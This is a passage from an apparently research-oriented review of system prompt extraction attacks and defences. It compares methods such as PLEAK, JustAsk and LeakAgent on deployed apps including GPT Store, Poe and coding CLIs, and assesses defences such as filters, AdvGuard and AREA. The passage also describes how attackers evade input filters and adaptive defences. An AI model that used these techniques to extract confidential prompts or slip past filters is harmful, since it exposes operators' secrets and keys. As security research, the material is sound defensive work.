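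All of these rankings may already be out of date. The newest target with a version number in the four-model comparison is Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. None of these re-tests of PLEAK and Raccoon includes a model released since mid-2026. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) instead uses a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the attacker tries to obtain a secret embedded in the prompt. It counts disclosure of the secret as leakage even if the rest of the prompt stays hidden, so the rate in its title is not comparable with scores for recovering a whole system prompt.

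## Tests on deployed applications

Researchers testing a deployed application usually do not know which model it uses or what its system prompt says, as they would if they had installed the prompt themselves. The operator may also filter the answers or change the model or prompt between queries, and the attacker sees only the replies. The value of a field test therefore depends largely on how the researchers decided whether a recovered text was genuine. Some chose applications with public prompts, while others relied on human judges, repeated answers or confirmation from developers.

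### Fifty Poe applications with public prompts

Developers on Poe can leave their system prompts visible. Hui and colleagues picked 50 such applications at random, attacked them as if the prompts were secret, and compared the output with the published prompts, which averaged 97 tokens. The applications ran on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the researchers did not know which model each one used. They attacked with four PLEAK queries optimized on LLaMA-2, using ChatGPT role descriptions as shadow prompts. The adapted versions of GCG and AutoDAN were optimized with the same shadow model and prompts.

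| Attack | Exact match | Substring match | Extended edit distance (lower is better) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted (Perez and Ribeiro) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.342 | 0.753 |
| Handcrafted (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.308 | 0.772 |
| Adapted GCG | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.626 | 0.383 |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.264 | 0.808 |
| PLEAK, one query | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.112 | 0.929 |
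| PLEAK, four queries | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.074 | 0.972 |

PLEAK recovered 34 of the 50 prompts word for word, and the better handcrafted set recovered 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals, about 53% to 80% for PLEAK and 10% to 34% for the handcrafted set, are wide because there were so few applications, but they do not overlap. With a single query, PLEAK recovered 21 prompts, more than any other method.

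Optimization may not be the main reason for this lead. PLEAK also made the applications return their prompts in a slightly altered form, which a filter for the exact wording would miss. Hui and colleagues credit this alteration with raising substring match by around 0.50. If that figure applies to these 50 applications, PLEAK would have scored about 0.22 without the alteration, no better than the handcrafted queries or AutoDAN. Hui and colleagues do not mention using the alteration with the other methods. They also did not know whether Poe or the developers filtered answers, so they could not explain why the alteration made such a difference.

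Tests that report only embedding similarity can make extraction look more successful than it was. Perez and Ribeiro's queries averaged 0.753 on this measure (last column of the table), although only 16% of the results contained the whole prompt and 2% matched it exactly.

Choosing public prompts let the researchers check extracted prompts against the originals and kept private information out of the study. It also excluded the 55% of Poe applications whose developers had set the prompt to confidential. Hui and colleagues report that PLEAK did equally well on open and closed prompts when they tested it on their own application. This suggests that Poe's privacy setting does not block the attack, but developers who want secrecy may also write different prompts, for example with an instruction not to disclose them.

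### Five commercial products

Zheng and colleagues tested JustAsk on 41 models, which they reached through OpenRouter. They describe these targets to a general audience as including widely deployed products, but a product adds its own system prompt and software to a model. The June 2026 version of their paper has better evidence about products, from a separate test that allowed JustAsk up to 15 attempts on each of five assistants.

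Two of the five, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are coding assistants that run in a terminal. Both are open source, so Zheng and colleagues could take the true system prompts from the code. The other three are closed source: the command-line agent of the code editor Cursor, the search assistant Perplexity Sonar, and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The scores are embedding similarities.

| Product | Reference text | JustAsk | JustAsk with Raccoon's queries added | Raccoon | PLEAK | output2prompt |
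|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Source code | 0.872 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.856 | 0.573 |
| Codex CLI | Source code | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.589 | 0.372 | 0.310 |
| Cursor | Not stated | 0.621 | 0.636 | 0.618 | 0.440 | 0.347 |
| Perplexity Sonar | Not stated | 0.680 | 0.727 | 0.450 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Copilot CLI | Not stated | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.445 |

On Gemini CLI, Raccoon's fixed, handwritten queries scored higher than JustAsk, and PLEAK came within 0.02 of JustAsk. Zheng and colleagues call the Gemini CLI result a strong validation of JustAsk, but it validates Raccoon at least as strongly. Gemini CLI seems to have been an easy target for any attack that asks for the prompt, since its developer had already published the text and had little reason to protect it.

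Codex CLI's prompt was harder to extract, although it is also public. JustAsk's similarity score was 0.671, far below the 1 that a complete copy would get. Output2prompt scored only 0.310 on the same prompt, so JustAsk probably recovered some of the content, but a similarity score cannot show which parts.

JustAsk combined with Raccoon's queries scored the same as Raccoon on Gemini CLI and the same as JustAsk alone on Codex CLI and Copilot CLI, as one would expect from running both attacks and keeping the better result. On Cursor and Perplexity Sonar, the combination did slightly better than either attack alone.

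A more basic problem is that the paper never identifies the ground truth behind its similarity scores for the three closed products, Cursor, Perplexity Sonar and Copilot CLI. A footnote offers readers "extracted ground-truth files", which suggests that some reference texts were extractions. If so, the scores would still have some value, but they would measure agreement between two extractions, which could share an omission or an invention. If the reference texts came from JustAsk, the comparison would also favour it over the other attacks. The paper also lists as a limitation that the researchers checked absolute fidelity only on their controlled set of prompts.

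The paper also doesn't state how many attempts the other attacks had in this test; the 15 attempts are JustAsk's. JustAsk leads Raccoon by only 0.003 on Cursor, so a few more attempts could reverse their order.

*System Prompt Open* checks the prompt extracted from Claude Code against leaked source code, which is more convincing for a closed product than checking it against another extraction.

### Twelve applications from the GPT Store

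Nie and colleagues attacked 12 GPT Store applications whose developers had not published their prompts, so researchers outside the team judged the extracted texts. LeakAgent reportedly succeeded on all 12, the handcrafted queries on nine and PLEAK on two.

An attack that succeeds on every application in a small sample may still fail on many others. If an attack works on a share p of all applications, it succeeds on all 12 in a random sample with probability p¹². This probability is 2.5% when p is about 74%, so that is the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for p. An attack that fails on one application in ten would still succeed on all 12 about 28% of the time.

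LeakAgent's lead over the handcrafted queries is also uncertain. Their results differed on three applications, and LeakAgent did better on all three, which would happen one time in eight if the attacks were equally good. Its lead over PLEAK is based on ten applications and is much too large to be due to chance.

The judges only decided whether each text was related to the application, so a good guess would also have passed. They did reject some outputs, as PLEAK's ten failures show, but those may have been refusals or gibberish, which are much easier to reject than a fluent invented prompt. The researchers could have tested the judges by including invented prompts based only on the applications' public descriptions.

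PLEAK's results on deployed applications vary widely. It recovered 68% of the Poe prompts exactly, but succeeded on only 31% of the 100 protected GPTs in the PRSA study and two of 12 here. The criteria for success differ, since the PRSA study compared how the copied and original applications behaved, but the decline is consistent with PLEAK's poor results on newer models in laboratory tests.

### A survey of 1,200 applications

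Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these field tests in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, a different paper from *PRSA*, whose first author is also called Yang. They selected 200 applications on each of six platforms. Most applications on OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe consist mainly of a system prompt. The other four platforms (ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi) also let developers add tools and multi-step workflows.

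The researchers collected queries from open-source security communities and sent each one ten times to every application, because a model's answers vary. They did not optimize the queries or adapt them to an application's replies. Repeating the attack requires no graphics processor or knowledge of the underlying model.

To confirm suspected leaks, the researchers reported the output to developers whose contact details they could find and asked whether it was the system prompt. For the other applications, they counted a leak only if the same query produced a suspected leak with consistent content in at least seven of its ten runs, and two researchers who read the logs separately both agreed that the application had leaked its prompt.

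The paper identifies the platforms only by letters, to avoid exposing any one of them:

| Platform | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications tested | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Applications that leaked | 178 | 181 | 186 | 162 | 170 | 187 |
| Share | 89.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 93.5% |

In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked their system prompts. The gap between platforms D and F is too large to be chance, but it can't be connected with a particular model or safeguard because the platforms are identified only by letter.

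Yang and colleagues call their study the first large-scale measurement of its kind and write that earlier work covered at most a few hundred applications on one platform. At least one single-platform study was larger. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) examined 14,904 custom GPTs and found 92.2% of them vulnerable to system prompt extraction. That is close to the rates in the six-platform survey, although the two studies may have used different definitions of a leak.

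### How reliable the count is

A developer's confirmation is the best evidence available for a private prompt, but the paper's main text does not report how many of the 1,064 cases were confirmed this way. The unconfirmed cases depend on the seven-in-ten rule and the two reviewers.

This rule can miss real leaks. A query that extracts the prompt half the time would reach seven successes in ten runs only 17% of the time, although an attacker needs only one. A query that works 90% of the time would pass in almost 99% of cases. The rule therefore mainly detects applications that leak reliably, and some of the 136 others may have leaked occasionally.

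False positives are also possible, because a model may invent nearly the same answer each time it gets the same query. The two reviewers could catch an invented answer that looked wrong, but not one that looked like a normal system prompt.

Still, the main finding can hold even with many such errors. The leakage rate would fall below half only if more than 464 of the 1,064 confirmed cases (44%) were false.

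The researchers could have measured the error rate on Poe. They write that they used indirect confirmation because applications do not publicly disclose their prompts, but Hui and colleagues found that 45% of Poe applications had not set their prompts to confidential. If many are still public, researchers could check the seven-in-ten rule against some of the published prompts to see how often it accepts a prompt the model made up.

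### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked prompts by how sensitive they were. The percentages are shares of the applications that leaked.

| Content | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic | 100% | The task and the rules for carrying it out |
| Workflow information | 5.1% | Names of workflows, tool calls and their parameters |
| Knowledge base content | 4.7% | Private documents attached to the application |
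| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | Names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | API keys, private service addresses, system identifiers |
| Internal instructions | 0.8% | A platform's rules against jailbreaks and injected commands |

The researchers judged that every leaked prompt revealed enough about the application's task and rules for someone to rebuild the application. Such copying is the usual commercial worry, but these details are also the weakest evidence that an extracted text is genuine, because a model can often infer an application's task from its name or behaviour.

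The access secrets are the most serious finding. The 1.6% corresponds to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put a key for Amap, a mapping service, into the system prompt so that the model could request routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could use the key at the developer's expense. A developer can avoid this by keeping the key in the application's own software and out of the model's input.

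Random keys and private addresses are unusually good evidence of a real extraction, because a model might hallucinate a convincing key once but is very unlikely to hallucinate the same one in seven out of ten runs.

The internal instructions came mostly from platform A and described how its model should recognize and refuse attacks. One developer's leaked application therefore exposed a safeguard that other applications on the platform may share. An attacker who knows what triggers a refusal can write requests that avoid those triggers.

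Yang and colleagues cite two earlier incidents that suggest what can follow a leak. In Windsurf, a coding agent, attackers could use what they learned from the prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain configuration files. In an email assistant, crafted messages could reveal the system prompt and bypass the controls on what the assistant was allowed to do. In both cases the weakness was in what the software permitted, and the prompt made it easier to find.

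### Applications that had forbidden disclosure

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure in their prompts, and some explicitly called the prompt confidential. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection.

The 52% covers only applications that leaked, so it does not establish this by itself. Nobody knows how many of the other 136 had similar instructions, since their prompts stayed hidden. But about 553 applications leaked despite an instruction. If all 136 others also had one, the leak rate among protected applications would be about 80% (553 of 689), and if fewer did, it would be higher.

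The effect of adding a protective instruction remains unknown. If all 136 applications that did not leak had one, then every unprotected application leaked, and the instructions prevented about a fifth of leaks. If none of the 136 had one, then every protected application leaked, compared with 79% of the unprotected ones. The second case would not mean that instructions cause leaks, because developers with more valuable prompts may be more likely to add them.

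A leakage rate of at least 80% is far above the 3% that Raccoon's best single queries achieved against GPT-4 with a defence, but below the 90% they achieved against Llama-2. The survey does not report which model each application used, so it is unclear whether the protected applications mostly ran on models that ignore defensive instructions, or whether newer queries get past models that used to obey them.

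### Why public queries were enough

In the survey, a list of public queries was enough to make most of the sampled applications disclose their prompt or something very like it, without the gradients, trained attacker models or adaptive agents described in earlier sections. Optimization might help extract prompts from the 11% of applications that did not leak, or produce more exact copies, but the survey did not test either possibility.

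Yang and colleagues chose applications by popularity, function and category, and took the same number from every platform regardless of its size, so the total of 88.7% is an average over six samples, not an estimate for all applications. Popular applications may have more careful developers than average, or many attackers may have already probed their prompts with queries that later entered the public collections. Other field tests also favor popular applications. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), for example, attacked the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the GPT Store, and counted an attack as successful if the GPT output its prompt as instructed.

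The survey's rates also can't be compared directly with laboratory scores. On Poe, Hui and colleagues found the whole prompt in only 24% of the results of the better handcrafted set, whereas the 2026 survey found leaks in at least 81% of applications on every platform, including Poe. Models that follow instructions more readily and a larger choice of queries may explain part of the increase. But the survey also counts a faithful paraphrase as a leak, which the substring test would score as zero. Without the true prompts, no one can rescore the survey by the stricter test to find out how much of the difference is real.

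### How the platforms responded

Hui and colleagues notified Poe of their results in December 2023 and were still waiting for an answer when they wrote their paper. Yang and colleagues sent reports to six platforms, including Poe, and all six acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave the researchers bounty acknowledgments.

The other four companies acknowledged the risk but did not assign it a severity. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's public policy, which states that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate, directly fixable bugs. The security organization OWASP, however, treats the problem as an application weakness and included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. The platforms did not identify a standard fix in their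 replies, and Yang and colleagues describe the problem as unresolved.

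## How automated attacks fare against defences

A developer can defend a system prompt by adding instructions to it, filtering queries or answers, training the model to refuse, or changing the form in which the model receives the prompt. Researchers often test such a defence by replaying existing attack queries. This tends to make the defence look stronger than it is, because those queries were chosen for working on undefended models.

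In a hypothetical example, an attacker can choose among 1,000 queries, of which 100 work on the undefended model, 60 work on the defended one, and only 5 work on both. Replaying the 100 known queries on the defended model gives a success rate of 5%, but an attacker who searches again against that model can find all 60 that work. The defence's developers may also have tuned it on the old queries, which lowers the replayed score further.

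### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the model to keep its prompt secret. Zheng and colleagues attacked four models under three conditions: no defence, a plain ban on revealing the prompt, and a long warning that describes known types of attack and how to respond to them. They scored the extracted prompts by their embedding similarity to the true prompt.

| Model | No defence | Plain ban | Warning about attack types |
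|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The ban lowered the average score by 6% and the warning lowered it by 18%. Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers can still learn a lot, because every score stayed above 0.5. But a failed extraction might also score around 0.5, since the researchers built the test prompts from such models' descriptions of themselves. The warning may therefore protect better than an 18% drop would normally indicate. However, the warning describes the same strategies that JustAsk chooses from, so the models were better prepared than they would be for an unfamiliar attack. The paper's main text does not report how the warning affected ordinary answers.

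Das and colleagues found much larger effects with their three queries, which they did not revise for the defences. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT role descriptions that the most successful query extracted.

| Model | No defence | Added instruction | Instructions before and after the prompt | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 98.0 | 0 | 0 | 32.3 |
| Falcon-3 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
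| Gemma-2 | 83.5 | 64.6 | 61.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 99.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Part of the contrast comes from Das and colleagues' success threshold of 0.9. In the other study, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.783 without any defence, so a typical extraction from it would have fallen short of that threshold.

The figures for the added instruction are also doubtful. With this defence, all three queries have exactly the same success rate for every model and prompt collection, even where that rate is as high as 78.7%. Without a defence, their rates differ by up to 41 percentage points. The researchers may have measured one query and entered the result three times.

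Optimized queries can be less sensitive than handcrafted ones to instructions that tell a model to ignore requests for its prompt. One of the original PLEAK experiments added such an instruction to hidden prompts made up of short questions about social situations. PLEAK still reached a substring match of 0.906, compared with 0.244 for the better handcrafted set. Putting the prompt in quotation marks was a stronger defence, limiting PLEAK to 0.485. However, PLEAK's queries had not been optimized on quoted prompts, so optimizing them again on such prompts might recover some of the lost performance.

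### Filters on queries and answers

An input filter is usually a small model that classifies each query before the main model receives it. Nie and colleagues put PromptGuard, an openly available classifier from Meta, in front of the 12 GPT Store applications they had attacked. They did not generate new queries for this test.

| Attack | Applications extracted, no filter | Applications extracted, PromptGuard |
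|---|---|---|
| PLEAK | 2 | 2 |
| Handcrafted queries | 9 | 0 |
| PromptFuzz | 10 | 0 |
| ReAct-Leak | 11 | 0 |
| LeakAgent | 12 | 12 |

On GPT-4o with known prompts, LeakAgent's similarity score was 0.745 with and without the PromptGuard filter. On Llama 3.1 8B, the filter lowered it from 0.718 to 0.589. Nie and colleagues suspect that PromptGuard had been trained on queries like the handcrafted ones, and that the other methods changed those queries too little to evade it. If so, the zeros in the table mainly show that the filter recognizes familiar queries. An attacker can run PromptGuard locally and discard any query it flags, so even the weaker methods might do better if they repeated their search with this check.

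*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports the same pattern in later tests of the newer Prompt Guard 2 and the open-source filter LLM Guard on queries from four attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged about 96% of the queries from the handcrafted attack by Zhang and colleagues, 57% of PLEAK's and 35% of LeakAgent's. LLM Guard flagged about 93%, 78% and 72% of the same three sets, respectively. Prompt Guard 2 also flagged between 3% and 13% of ordinary queries, a high false-positive rate for a filter that misses most of LeakAgent's queries.

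Filters built for other attacks work poorly against extraction queries. DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, caught 38.3% of the extraction queries that Yang and colleagues tested. It checks for instructions that tell the model to abandon its task, which an extraction query need not contain.

Output filters compare the answer with the system prompt instead. The PLEAK paper tested a filter that deletes every sentence of the prompt from the answer, using its 50 Poe applications. The filter lowered PLEAK's exact match from 0.68 to 0.30 and its substring match from 0.72 to 0.34, while no other attack recovered any prompt exactly. Where PLEAK still succeeded, it evaded the filter because the answers did not contain the prompt in its original form.

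The output filter that Das and colleagues tested withholds any answer that contains the whole prompt or a long enough run of its words. Their attack queries are designed to extract an exact copy of the prompt, which is the easiest kind of leak for this filter to catch. Even so, with one of the queries, the filter let through 32% of the role descriptions on Llama-3. A stricter threshold would catch more leaks but also block more legitimate answers that share phrases with the prompt.

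### Detecting a series of related queries

An attacker who keeps rewording a request leaves a series of similar queries, even if each one looks harmless. AdvGuard, the detector that *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* proposes, uses this in four steps:

1. A classifier scores each query by itself and blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. The program links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided that their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.
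3. It adds up the similarities within each connected group, and a statistical test picks out groups with an unusually high total.
4. A graph neural network, which classifies patterns of connections, decides whether such a group is an attack. If it is, the program blocks the rest of the session.

The last step is there because ordinary users also send series of similar queries, for example when they revise a text over many turns.

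The researchers tested AdvGuard and four other defences against the attacks on four open models: GPT-2, Falcon 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The table gives the range of substring-match scores across the models.

| Defence | PLEAK | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Protective instructions around the user's query | 0.48–0.91 | 0.37–0.95 |
| Output filter | 0.09–0.29 | 0.09–0.33 |
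| Prompt Obfuscation | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.14 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| AdvGuard | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.09 |

PromptKeeper did slightly better than AdvGuard. It tests whether an answer's probabilities suggest a leak and replaces the answer if they do. But AdvGuard needs only the queries, so a developer can use it without access to the model or its answers.

The attacks ran with the defence in place, and blocked queries received a refusal. This is a better test than replaying old queries, but it favours a detector that relies on a long query history. LeakAgent sends many queries while it trains, and AdvGuard checked all of them. A real attacker can train on a model with a known prompt and send only a few finished queries to the target. PLEAK searches on a shadow model, so refusals from the target do not guide its search.

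AdvGuard's steps 3 and 4 apply only once a group contains 30 queries. JustAsk stops after at most 20 attempts, and PLEAK needed four queries on Poe. Against attacks this short, AdvGuard depends on the classifier in step 1, which caught at least 95% of attack queries in one experiment but 69% in another. If each query independently has a 31% chance of passing, at least one of five will pass 84% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection, and their threat model excludes attackers who spread queries over several accounts.

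AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of ordinary queries and took 33 milliseconds per query on average. In the mixed-query tests, one query in ten was an attack, but attacks on a real service are probably much rarer. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector flags every attack along with 1% of ordinary queries, about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

### Training the model to refuse

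Nie and colleagues also tested two defences that change the model's weights. The first, SecAlign, trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. They built the second by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to answer LeakAgent's queries with a fixed refusal. They then reran every attack on the defended models to generate new queries. The table gives the similarity scores; an attack that fails completely scores about 0.05.

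| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on LeakAgent's queries | Llama 3 8B with SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLEAK | 0.084 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| PromptFuzz | 0.252 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| ReAct-Leak | 0.615 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| LeakAgent | 0.718 | 0.063 | 0.085 |

These results are strong because the attackers could adapt. They still don't show that no working query exists, because LeakAgent's training is unstable and has few partial successes to build on when a model refuses almost everything. ReAct-Leak, which doesn't depend on training, extracted more than LeakAgent from the fine-tuned model.

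SecAlign made the model much less useful. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 54.3% on classifying film reviews and from 11.6% to 4.0% on mathematics problems. In one example, a model that should have translated a French greeting instead returned a lightly edited copy of its instructions. Nie and colleagues present this as a failure to follow instructions, but the reply also disclosed the instructions to a user who had not asked for them.

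Fine-tuning on LeakAgent's queries reduced task performance less. Accuracy stayed at 90.5% on film reviews and rose from 34.3% to 37.7% in mathematics, while the reading-comprehension score fell from 0.513 to 0.459. None of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmless questions that resemble an attack, such as a user asking what the assistant can do.

StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, lowered the average score of the handcrafted queries only from 0.569 to 0.501, so the researchers did not test it further.

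### LeakBench

Yang and colleagues, who also ran the survey of 1,200 applications, built LeakBench in 2026 to measure protection and usability together. It has 50 system prompts from public collections, about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt, and 200 attack queries for each of three open models. The attacks come from online security communities, handcrafted attacks in earlier papers, and the queries published with PLEAK.

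Four of the seven defences add protective text to the prompt: Random Insertion, Repeated Prefix, Fake Prompt and Only Local Lookup. A fifth, PromptKeeper, checks the output. The other two remove the prompt's text from the model's input, so the model has no text to copy when an attack requests it. PromptObfuscation replaces the text with learned vectors, and SysVec injects vectors into the model's intermediate layers.

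The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Its last two rows come from a later experiment on the same benchmark, which tested a single defensive instruction and AREA, the researchers' own defence. A language model scored leakage, answer quality and consistency with the undefended application, each from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Embedding similarity (lower is better) | Answer quality | Consistency |
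|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | 6.02 | 0.72 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated Prefix | 5.63 | 0.61 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Fake Prompt | 6.20 | 0.72 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Only Local Lookup | 7.09 | 0.75 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 0.57 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 0.16 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 0.14 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| Defensive instruction | 6.14 | 0.68 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
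| AREA | 1.40 | 0.13 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

Of the seven existing defences, those that kept the application useful leaked a lot. PromptObfuscation and SysVec leaked little but made the application worse. Yang and colleagues explain that these two learn a prompt's effects from a limited set of example questions and lose rules that those examples don't trigger. The main results don't include an undefended model, so they show how the defences rank but not how much the weaker ones helped.

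PromptKeeper did much worse here than in the AdvGuard study, where almost nothing leaked. It relies on the probabilities of ordinary answers falling within a narrow range, but answers to LeakBench's open-ended questions vary widely, so it often wrongly flags them as leaks. Its leakage score also varied by model and was much lower, at about 2.5, on the other two. Results from one model and one set of queries therefore don't reliably predict how this defence performs on others.

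The researchers did not re-optimize PLEAK's queries for each defence, so PromptObfuscation and SysVec showed low leakage only against queries that had not been optimized against them. Removing the prompt's text also cannot stop an attacker from inferring the prompt from ordinary answers, as output2prompt does. Those answers reveal more when a defence better preserves the application's behaviour.

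### Why defensive instructions fail

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model computes a score ℓᵢ for each earlier token i and turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ)

The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 200 attack queries and 100 defensive instructions, which gave 200,000 cases per model. For each case they computed the share of attention that went to the defensive instruction:

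DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

Here A_def is the average attention weight on the tokens of the defensive instruction, and A_adv is the average attention weight on the tokens of the attack query. Successful attacks tended to have a lower DAR than failed ones, even for the first token of the answer. The researchers call this shift toward the query attention drift.

The researchers traced the effect through the model's computation and found that its internal representations of the two texts hardly differ in magnitude, but the query's tokens get slightly higher scores. They attribute the higher scores to a closer match between those tokens and what the model is about to write. The exponential function then enlarges the difference in scores.

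The published averages explain only part of the effect. On Llama-2, 1.54% of the query's tokens had a score of at least zero, with a mean of 0.335, compared with 1.39% and 0.242 for the defensive instruction. If every such token had the mean score and the others contributed nothing, the query would get about 1.2 times as much attention as the instruction ((1.54 / 1.39) × exp(0.335 − 0.242)). That gives a DAR of 0.45, close to an even split. In the researchers' example of a successful attack, the instruction gets almost no attention, so a few tokens with much higher scores must account for most of the difference.

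A low DAR may also be a symptom of compliance rather than its cause, since a model about to comply with a query will probably attend to that query, whatever made it comply.

### AREA

AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring) keeps the text of the system prompt and adds a defensive instruction, which includes a fixed refusal sentence. After the instruction comes a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors that correspond to no words. The model's weights stay the same. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

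L = λₜLₜ + λ_bL_b + λᵤLᵤ

Lₜ falls as the first token of the answer attends more to the defensive instruction and less to the user's query. L_b falls as the model becomes more likely to respond to an attack with the refusal sentence. Lᵤ measures how much the answers to ordinary questions differ from those of the undefended application. The training data consist of 200 general questions and 20 attack queries.

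On Llama 3.1 8B, AREA leaked almost as little as SysVec and was nearly as useful as the prompt-based defences. Across the three models, its average usability was 33% to 45% higher than PromptObfuscation's and SysVec's. But AREA's success is weak evidence for the attention explanation, because L_b trains the refusal directly and might account for much of the protection.

Training AREA takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor, and the operator must have access to the model's embeddings. Yang and colleagues also converted AREA's vectors to ordinary tokens and tested them on three agents whose software accepts only text. The converted version still reduced leakage in multi-turn conversations and left the agents about as functional as they were without a defence. PromptObfuscation impaired the agent with many rules and the one that looks up documents.

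### Attackers who know the defence

Yang and colleagues then attacked AREA with queries written to defeat it. Four types of query produced leakage scores of 6.09 to 7.54 on the undefended model and 1.00 to 1.34 with AREA. These queries were new, but the researchers wrote them in advance and did not revise them after each answer.

In a harder test, a language model repeatedly rewrote queries using one of three kinds of feedback. In one version, it optimized queries on system prompts it already had. These queries achieved almost complete leakage on those prompts but recovered much less from new prompts protected by AREA. In another version, it used only the target's visible answers, and leakage rose slightly over time.

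The third version used the same candidate queries as the second but selected the best ones by comparing the answers with the true prompt. Embedding similarity rose to about 0.67 after 90 rounds. The answers mostly paraphrased the prompt or described it in general terms. A real attacker cannot select queries this way, so 0.67 is roughly the upper limit for that set of candidates. But the attacker that saw only the answers had generated the same successful queries and could not identify them. AREA's protection in that test therefore depended partly on the attacker failing to recognize a leak. An attacker might partly overcome this by checking whether repeated extractions agree.

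Adjusting λᵤ, the weight on preserving ordinary answers, restored much of the protection against this attack. The researchers chose the new value after seeing the attack succeed, so the improved result has the same weakness as a test on old queries.
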